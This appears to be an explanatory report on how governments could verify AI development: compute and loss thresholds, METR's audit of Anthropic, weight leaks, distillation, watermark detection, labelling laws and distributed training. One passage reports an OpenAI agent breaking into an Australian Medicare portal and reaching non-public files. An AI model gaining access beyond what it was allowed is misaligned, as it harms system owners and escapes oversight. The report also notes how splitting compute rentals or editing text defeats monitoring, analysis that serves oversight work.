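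The shape of the curve may also be an artefact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Outsiders would need to know how much compute went into each of the 13 models to choose between these explanations. The revoked executive order would have given the US government some of that information.

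*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post in which OpenAI released the figures, proposes loss as a shared measure for the industry. Developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. One clear advantage of loss over FLOP is that it reflects better data and algorithms as well as more chips.

Loss also has serious problems as a legal threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. According to Lorica, Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement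 learning.

Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 180 tokens with an average of 0.65. Both have a total loss of 117, so they predict the passage equally well, but a rule against going below 0.70 per token would stop only the second. Regulators could avoid this by measuring loss per character. They would also need a test text that no developer had trained on, and someone other than the developer to run the test.

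### METR at Anthropic

Outsiders have studied a leading developer's internal figures at length once. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined records at Anthropic and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined the company's benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and internal use of AI.

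METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI helping with the research.

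METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not why Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed. A government receiving accurate FLOP reports from the company would therefore have seen nothing unusual. This is better evidence than OpenAI's loss curve against relying on FLOP, because METR could examine the compute figures.

The cause of the acceleration is still disputed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong page, observes that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might be the same step, taken a year later. That would be less alarming, because it would be a single change of method and not the start of AI-driven research that keeps getting faster. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration.

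Readers can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which a regulator would need to keep a compute threshold up to date. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered.

The published and private versions of an earlier Anthropic report also differed. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe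 from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An outside review by METR (2026) found a simpler error in Anthropic's previous report, from February, where the company had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show it.

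These reviews depended on the company's consent. Partway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, and METR could not require it. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. The AI Office does not need a company's consent, and the auditors in Illinois will not need it either. A government could also read commercially sensitive evidence in confidence, which would give companies less reason to withhold it. The public would still have to trust the officials' judgement, as it now has to trust METR's.

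### Cloud companies as reporters

Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of what a regulator would need to check a developer's FLOP figure, but Ansari notes that each company sees only its own machines.

Under "know your customer" rules, a cloud company would also have to verify who is renting large amounts of compute, much as a bank verifies who is opening an account. It would record the customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. The 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to draft such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies, and the department proposed one in January 2024.

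Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. The companies would not have to look at the customer's data or code. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations corresponds to about 69 million H100-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at about 35 million.

A customer could avoid that warning by renting 23 million hours from each of three companies. Regulators would notice only if they combined the three companies' records. Software that recognises training from power use and network traffic also becomes less accurate when a developer splits a run between providers.

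Honest customers would set off false alarms, since a chatbot company could use 35 million chip-hours to answer questions without training a large model. The cloud company would have to ask the customer or study the pattern of use to find out more.

Google has no outside cloud supplier to report on it, so regulators could turn to auditors, employees or data from the chips. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that record the operations it performs, and other designers could add similar ones. But Nvidia made those counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against a determined cheat because the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software.

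## Model weights: leaks, downloads and copying

When a training run ends, the chips move on to other work and the developer is left with a file of weights. Even the largest such file fits on a portable drive, and because copying leaves the original in place, an inventory would not reveal a theft. Copying is also quick:

seconds to copy = size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

| Model | Parameters | Size at one byte each | Time to copy at one gigabit per second |
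|---|---|---|---|
| Largest LLaMA model (Meta, 2023) | 65 billion | 65 gigabytes | 9 minutes |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 405 gigabytes | 54 minutes |
| A model with one trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours |
| Largest Chinese open-weight model released from January to July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 2.8 terabytes | 6.2 hours |

Many developers use two bytes per parameter, which doubles these figures, while compressed versions use half a byte, which halves them but loses some quality. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the file for a leading model at several terabytes and called stealing it "non-trivial but possible". Toner heads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

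### Guarding the file before release

Until a developer publishes a model, its weights are stored in relatively few places. These include the training cluster's storage and the servers that run the model for customers, which may be in several datacenters owned by other companies.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, examined how to protect those places. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack, from stolen passwords to bribed employees, and defined five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Among other measures, they recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

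The file's size also helps the defender. A server that sends customers 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, transmits only 40 kilobytes a second. If the company capped outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief would need about 290 days to send out a terabyte. The cap would not stop an employee who can plug in a drive and copy the file.

Model weights are at least a single thing to guard, whereas RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes a company's methods as spread across code, messages and people's memories.

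None of the thefts that Toner lists involved the weights of a leading model. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its methods. The public learned of the breach from the *New York Times* more than a year later. Linwei Ding, a Google employee, copied confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many of them about the company's TPU chips, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

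### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone on the internet forum 4chan posted a link to the files. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so the files did not come from a single server.

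Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, but people who already had the files kept sharing them. In March a team at Stanford University spent less than $600 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and training the smallest LLaMA model on them. The resulting chatbot followed instructions fairly well. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to ask how it had assessed the risks. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

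The leaker advertised this leak, so Meta did not have to detect it. Meta knew what had leaked and could invoke copyright law, but its attempt to recall the files failed within days. A thief who kept the files private would have been much harder to notice, but would also have spread them less.

### Billions of downloads

Most developers who publish weights use Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than three million public models and counts how often people download each one.

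The most popular family of open-weight models is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads in six months, but the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. CCPIT gives 2.045 billion downloads from Hugging Face alone in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 modified versions of Qwen, while Hugging Face's autumn report has just over 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Since figures differ this much even for the most closely watched open-weight models, a regulator can't expect a precise count.

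Downloads are also a poor measure of copies. One company's software may fetch the same file every night, while another may download it once and install it on a thousand machines. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, among models of known size on Hugging Face, small ones with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1 percent.

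Even so, the largest models spread too widely for anyone to recall them. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, showed about 410,000 downloads roughly a week later. Even if 99% of those were repeats, about 4,100 people or organisations would have had the file. Deleting the model from Hugging Face would not remove those copies.

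### Training on a rival's answers

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It can buy the model's answers like any other customer and train its own model on them, a method called distillation.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so individual accounts would not necessarily have looked suspicious and a company has to find the links between them. Toner notes that strict filters would probably also block legitimate customers.

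If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train its V3 model. The answers could not have replaced pre-training, but a modest number of good examples can be valuable in post-training, as the Stanford team found. Toner thinks distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages but not copy a whole model. She thinks it is probably not the main reason Chinese companies stay close behind American ones.

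The US government has backed the companies' accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo in April described "industrial-scale" campaigns. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, three agencies named six Chinese firms that they said had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. Their advisory also listed which models each firm had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

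Outsiders can't check much of this, because the account records belong to companies that compete with the accused. The agencies' details make the general claim more credible, but they don't show how much the Chinese models gained. Once a company has spotted a campaign, it can close the accounts but can't retrieve the answers. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that Washington's plans will frighten the Chinese laboratories.

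### Tracing a model to its source

Researchers can test whether one model comes from another in several ways. If they have both models' weights, they can compare them directly. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they share a design. If someone copies a model and trains it a little further, its weights stay close to the original's.

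Anyone who can only query a suspected copy needs a fingerprint to identify it. The owner creates one before release by training the model to give odd, fixed answers to a few secret prompts. If an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each answer, and the prompts are independent, its chance of giving all the answers in a set of five is one in 10¹⁵.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face without saying who had made it. People noticed that its answers were much like those of models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older model. He did not demand its removal, and jokingly suggested that the uploader credit the company.

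Heavy retraining can weaken a fingerprint. Distillation is harder to prove, because the student model starts from its own random weights, so comparing the two models' files shows no copying. Some researchers therefore put statistical patterns in a model's answers and look for them in models trained on those answers. Output in which a model is named as ChatGPT is weak evidence of distillation, since the public internet contains a lot of ChatGPT's text.

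All these tests require a suspect model to examine. An owner can use them to trace the origin of a model on a public website, but not to find a copy on a private server. They also don't identify the leaker, unless the owner gave each recipient a differently marked copy.

### Export rules for weights

The US rule of January 2025 that would have capped chip imports would also have required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, so nobody found out how well it would have worked. The licence requirement would probably have constrained companies that wanted to install their models in foreign datacenters, since they have contracts and staff there, but a spy who had copied the weights would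 have ignored it.

The US government has since restricted access to two models, which is different from restricting their weights. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend use of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular leading model. The government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort customers by nationality. The government lifted the order after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

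That complete recall was possible because customers had never held the weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and no order to the company could switch off the copies people have downloaded. On a software engineering test in Hugging Face's autumn report, Kimi K3 solved 69 percent of the tasks and Fable 5 solved 70 percent. The test does not measure skill at cyberattacks, so Kimi K3 may not pose the particular danger that worried the US government.

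China is drawing a similar line between a model's weights and its outputs. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through an API (a software connection to a model that stays on the developer's servers), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. It would ban a few exports altogether, such as the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

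EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reported that the list was still a draft at the end of October, but that companies had been required to register some transfers in advance since the day it was published. The ministry cannot control the Qwen models that have already been downloaded, and the draft's exemption for public technology reflects this. The draft could still affect what Alibaba publishes next.

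### The argument over open release

Critics object to open release mainly because it is permanent. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user, but people who have an open model's weights can keep the old version. They can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer has no record of what they ask it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports both concerns.

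Supporters of open weights answer that closed models leave everyone dependent on a few companies' accounts of their own products. According to Hugging Face, three times as many papers at the latest three major AI conferences used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. Researchers who have the weights can examine how a model works and repeat each other's experiments. Hugging Face (2026) also argues that governments can adapt open models to local data under their own laws, without relying on foreign cloud companies.

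Published weights don't let outsiders inspect everything about a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours openness, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Outside researchers can test what such a model does but may not be able to trace that behaviour to its training data.

Many of the benefits of open models come from small ones. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Fears of catastrophic misuse mostly concern the largest models, which make up a tiny share of downloads. A government could therefore require tests before the release of very large models and leave most open development alone, at least until smaller models reach the same abilities.

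A government gains more from keeping a model closed the longer an open-weight model takes to match it. Hugging Face puts the delay at two to five months, and Mozilla at about four. The gap is much wider in some fields. On a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent. Guarding a leading model's weights may therefore preserve its lead for only a few months in programming but considerably longer in science.

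### Thefts without a report

Someone can steal model weights without leaving the kinds of evidence that investigators can use to find smuggled chips, such as customs records, sellers' advertisements and gaps in a company's stock. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original, so the copy could be misused without anyone noticing the theft.

The public cases are therefore a skewed sample. They involve leakers who posted the files, an employee whom prosecutors caught, and companies that needed thousands of accounts to collect answers. An intelligence agency that wanted a model for its own use would have no reason to publish it or let strangers query it. Toner's list of known thefts includes no leading model's weights, but that would be true whether nobody had ever taken them or a capable government had quietly taken several.

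## Outputs: detection experiments, labels and incident reports

Someone who steals a model's weights has to run the model to gain anything from it, and its outputs may be visible even if the theft was not. A government might therefore try to govern AI by monitoring its outputs. Officials could examine texts, images and recordings for signs that a model produced them. They could ask AI companies for logs of users' requests and the model's responses. They could also rely on reports of harm from companies, victims and journalists.

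An essay normally carries no record of whether a person or an AI wrote it. Some software can estimate this from the style, without help from AI companies. But *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes such software as inconsistent and warns that it may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. OpenAI withdrew its style-based detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. Several large AI companies have since turned to watermarks, which they add while the model generates text.

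### How a text watermark works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast", to explain that a watermark changes only the source of the random number. The software computes the number from a secret key and the last few words. Readers see an ordinary sentence, but anyone with the key can test whether the word choices fit the key.

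Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the method in the 2024 study, picks each token in a knockout tournament. In a small version with three rounds, the model draws eight candidates, which might be "grey" five times and "overcast" three times. The key and the previous four tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for each word in every round. The method compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher value and breaks ties at random, until one is left to become the next word. The values change with the preceding words, so the method doesn't favour "grey" throughout a text.

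To test a passage, a detector with the key recalculates the values:

watermark score = sum of the values for all tokens and rounds ÷ (number of tokens × number of rounds)

Ordinary text should average about 0.5, and watermarked text slightly more. Because the difference is small, a detector needs a long passage. In a simpler, hypothetical scheme, the key might favour 50 percent of the words in ordinary text and 60 percent in watermarked text. A detector that wrongly flags at most 1 percent of ordinary passages would then catch about 16 percent of watermarked passages at 50 words, 69 percent at 200 words and almost all at 800 words.

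The watermark also depends on the model having several suitable words to choose from. After "2 + 2 =" there is usually only one good answer, so the key cannot affect the choice. Computer code and short factual answers therefore carry a weaker watermark.

### Tests of text watermarks

Google tested whether its SynthID-Text watermark made answers worse by sending a random share of the questions put to its Gemini chatbot to a watermarked model and comparing users' ratings across about 20 million responses. Approval rates differed by 0.01 percent and disapproval rates by 0.02 percent, which could easily be chance. In a smaller controlled test, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference. Dathathri and colleagues also found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the best earlier watermarking method that leaves text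 quality unchanged.

Independent researchers later obtained weaker detection results. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two fairly small open-weight models. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, their detector caught 39 percent of 200-token passages and 56 to 59 percent of 400-token passages. On code it did barely better than chance, partly because more than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The detector only averaged the watermark values, and a trained one might do better.

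The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of ordinary prose. The share of programs that passed their tests fell by three percentage points on one model and did not fall on the other. Users who complained that watermarks would ruin Claude's code were therefore mostly wrong, at least about this version. The watermark is weak on code, which is a bigger problem for regulators than for programmers.

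Companies report better detection for their own systems. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's watermark is detectable in about 80 percent of 200-token passages at a target of 1 percent false alarms. Detection falls to 17 percent when a quarter of the words are changed. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91 to 95 percent with 0.1 percent false alarms. These tests used different models and texts, so they don't establish which method is best.

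### How often a flag is right

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common AI-written texts are. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 texts come from a model with a watermark. A detector that catches 90 percent of them finds 45. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 950, it adds 9.5 false alarms on average, so

share of flags that are right = 45 ÷ (45 + 9.5) = 83 percent

The table repeats the calculation with the companies' figures.

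| Detector | Marked texts caught, out of 50 | Other texts flagged, out of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| OpenAI, unedited text | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |
| OpenAI, after a quarter of the words change | 8.5 | 9.5 | 47% |
| Mistral, at a 93% detection rate | 46.5 | 0.95 | 98% |

If only ten of the 1,000 texts came from the model, fewer than half of the flags raised by the detector in the example would be correct. A flag might justify a closer look at an essay, but not a punishment. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent helps more than catching the last few marked texts.

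Even a correctly detected watermark proves little about authorship. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text either, because each company has its own key and its detector finds only its own watermark. A school or ministry would have to query every company's detector, since no shared detector exists.

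### Images, audio and lost marks

An image or recording can carry a signed note in its metadata (information stored alongside the picture or sound) naming the tool that made it, a watermark in the picture or sound itself, or both. The industry standard for the signed notes is C2PA. OpenAI uses both marks for images and has released public tools for checking images and audio from its models. But OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", and the company is giving researchers access to text detection first.

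Image and audio watermarks don't reliably survive hostile tests, even though a picture can spread a signal across millions of pixels, while a short message may have only 50 words. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner reported in 2025 that, after their attacks, none of the image watermarks they attacked was still detected more than 43 percent of the time. Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks that year and found that none withstood every kind of distortion.

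Marks can also disappear by accident, for example when someone re-saves a file without its metadata. Someone running an open-weight model can leave out the watermark, because they control the software that picks the words. Watermarks are therefore most useful for identifying AI text and images whose makers aren't trying to hide their origin, which includes a lot of AI output but probably not the work of careful fraudsters.

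### Labelling rules in China and the European Union

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. The EU's equivalent, Article 50 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's guide to the law's timetable, *AI Act*, certain providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

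| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mark for machines | Metadata with the provider's name or code; the rules encourage watermarks | Required, but the provider chooses the technique |
| Label for people | Services must visibly label chatbot text, synthetic voices, generated faces and similar content | Users of AI systems must disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest |
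| Duty of online platforms | Check uploads for marks and label them as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content | None in Article 50 |
| Main exception | A service may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility | Tools that only help with standard editing |

The Chinese rules use platforms as third-party reporters. A video site must check for the mark an AI company left, so the state does not rely on that company alone. A service that supplies a file without a visible label must keep records of the request for at least six months, and officials can consult those records in place of the label.

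The EU rules leave more decisions to the provider. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code that accepts watermarking as one way to comply. Anthropic promised to mark text from new Claude models worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the marks to one region. OpenAI planned to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU and to let software developers elsewhere opt in.

Compliance is hard to check from outside. Stellman (2026) complains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that three months after Anthropic announced Claude's watermark, most people could not test a text for it. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company has good reason to switch the watermark off where words are predictable, as in code, and that no company discloses how often it does so. Someone wrongly flagged by a detector can challenge the result only through the company that runs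 it. Nemecek and colleagues recommend that companies release matching texts with and without the watermark, and that accredited auditors inspect how companies handle their keys, neither of which would require publishing a key.

### Logs and the Medicare breach

Watermarks can help identify AI-generated text that people share, but they rely on arbitrary word choices, and the actions AI agents take on other computers leave little room for those. The company running an agent can instead record its actions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the EU's AI Office told companies in July that they could analyse how people use a model as part of monitoring its risks after release. If someone reviews the logs, they may find dangers that tests before release missed.

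In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) uses Australian press reports and OpenAI's account to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
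|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access without a password |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
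| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI evidently had enough records to reconstruct the breach, but its staff did not find the activity for about two months, when a separate July incident involving Hugging Face prompted them to look. The company then took almost four more weeks to tell the government. It has said that it wanted to finish its investigation first and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The agency that ran the portal apparently did not notice the breach until it read the email.

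The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia asked OpenAI for details 12 days after receiving the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays and worries found in officials' emails and texts. A reporting duty is of limited use if the report goes to an inbox that staff check once a day and nobody there knows whom to call.

### What faster reporting would have changed

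New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day deadline both run from when the company learns of the incident. If OpenAI found the breach on 15 August, the deadlines would have fallen on 18 August in New York and 30 August in California.

| Deadline | Latest date for a report | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days after discovery | 30 August | 11 |
| 72 hours after discovery | 18 August | 23 |
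| 72 hours after the breach, if OpenAI had found it at once | 21 June | 81 |

Even the stricter deadline would have cut the 84-day delay by less than a third. Faster detection would have saved much more time, but neither law sets a deadline for discovering an incident.

These laws might not have helped Australia. The reports go to officials in New York or California, and the laws don't require a company to tell a foreign government whose computers its model has entered. California's definition of a reportable incident also centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a breach of a statistics portal might not have qualified. A rule for cases like this would have to cover unauthorised access by an agent and require the developer to notify the affected system's owner.

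### How complete the reports are

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents become public. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, and California's lawsuit against the company alleges that it acknowledged 80 or more to investigators. If these are the same kind of event, at most about a third had been made public. No court has tested the allegation yet, and other developers may disclose a larger or smaller share.

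The 80 incidents would include only those that OpenAI had found. Estimates of chip smuggling similarly depend on the unknown share of cases that investigators miss. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents, so it may look more dangerous than a competitor that doesn't search. Regulators who compared only the totals would reward the competitor. They could instead ask each company what it searched, how it searched and how long an incident typically went unnoticed.

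Developers of open-weight models have no such logs to search. Victims and security researchers would have to report incidents involving those models, and they may not be able to tell which model was used.

### Watching outputs means watching users

Outputs are closer to the harm than chips or electricity are. A fake recording can damage its victim whether the model that made it took 10²³ or 10²⁶ operations to train. But there are billions of outputs, and most are harmless. If a service handled a billion requests a day and its software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, there would be a million false alarms daily. If each reviewer checked 500 a day, the company would need 2,000 reviewers, who would be reading private conversations about illnesses, debts and marriages.

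Tracing a text to the model that produced it is more intrusive than counting the chips in a datacenter, which an inspector can do without learning what anyone typed. A company could store every answer and compare suspicious texts with the archive, but Dathathri and colleagues note that this would mean storing all of its users' interactions with the model.

Watermarks can make such an archive unnecessary, but they can also be used to identify users. A company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text to a customer by testing which key matches it. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key contains anything about users. Nemecek and colleagues don't dispute this, but they explain that nobody could confirm it from the text, because only an audit of the keys would show whether customers share one.

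A government could limit the intrusion by leaving logs with the companies and demanding only those connected to a reported incident. Officials would then not see most users' conversations. But someone would have to notice the harm first, which took two months in the Medicare case.

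## Distributed production: training experiments and the spread to small hardware

Officials who can't read billions of outputs may prefer to watch where developers train models. That works best while developers use a few very large datacenters, but three changes could make it harder. One company can train a single model across several large linked sites. Many independent participants can train a model together over the internet. And a finished model's abilities can move to cheap machines, wherever it was trained.

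People often use the same terms for training across a company's linked sites and training by internet volunteers. Kryś and colleagues propose "distributed training" for one organisation coordinating several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. They propose "decentralised training" for a community that supplies the computers without a central coordinator, and their example is INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with partners on several continents. The distinction matters to a regulator because satellites can photograph a 400-megawatt datacenter just as easily after its owner connects it to another one, but they would not pick out twenty rented servers in twenty buildings.

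Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no project had yet achieved full decentralisation. One organisation typically still ran the server that combined participants' work, or told participants what to do.

### Training with less communication

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its share of a batch of text. After every step, the groups exchange their proposed adjustments to the weights, average them and apply the result, so the copies stay identical. The adjustments take up as much space as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a home connection would need about eight days to exchange one set of adjustments for DeepSeek-V3. Training that model took about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

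In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that makes exchanges much rarer. Each site starts from the same shared weights and trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then combine their results:

average change = sum over all sites of (shared weights − that site's new weights) ÷ number of sites

new shared weights = shared weights − step size × average change

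The method also carries over part of the previous change, which gives better results than simple averaging. Every site then copies the new shared weights and resumes training. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data, and the DiLoCo team found only a small loss of quality.

In INTELLECT-1, participants computed for 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging results, so their chips worked 82 percent of the time. If they had exchanged the same amount of data after every step, they would have waited 8 minutes for every 23 seconds of computing, and their chips would have worked about 4 percent of the time.

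Besides the time spent waiting, splitting a run across copies makes training less efficient. Each copy sees different text, so the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them doesn't fully correct this. According to Epoch AI, using eight copies instead of one has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as many operations as a run in one place. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model with that many copies.

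### One company, several large sites

Leading developers link sites mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that American grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests for 200 MW or more. A company that needs several gigawatts may find it easier to ask for a few hundred megawatts in each of several regions.

Epoch AI's researchers tested the idea on paper with a training run that would use 10 GW. They picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each, imagined a datacenter beside every plant, and joined the datacenters with 4,800 km of optical fibre. This design doesn't need DiLoCo, because the cables are fast enough for an exchange after every step. For a model with 72 trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange takes

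1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second + 0.024 seconds of travel time ≈ 0.22 seconds

A step takes almost five seconds, so the exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The cables and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the datacenters. The link would have to be 30 times as fast as a major transatlantic cable, but the design doesn't depend on any undiscovered technology.

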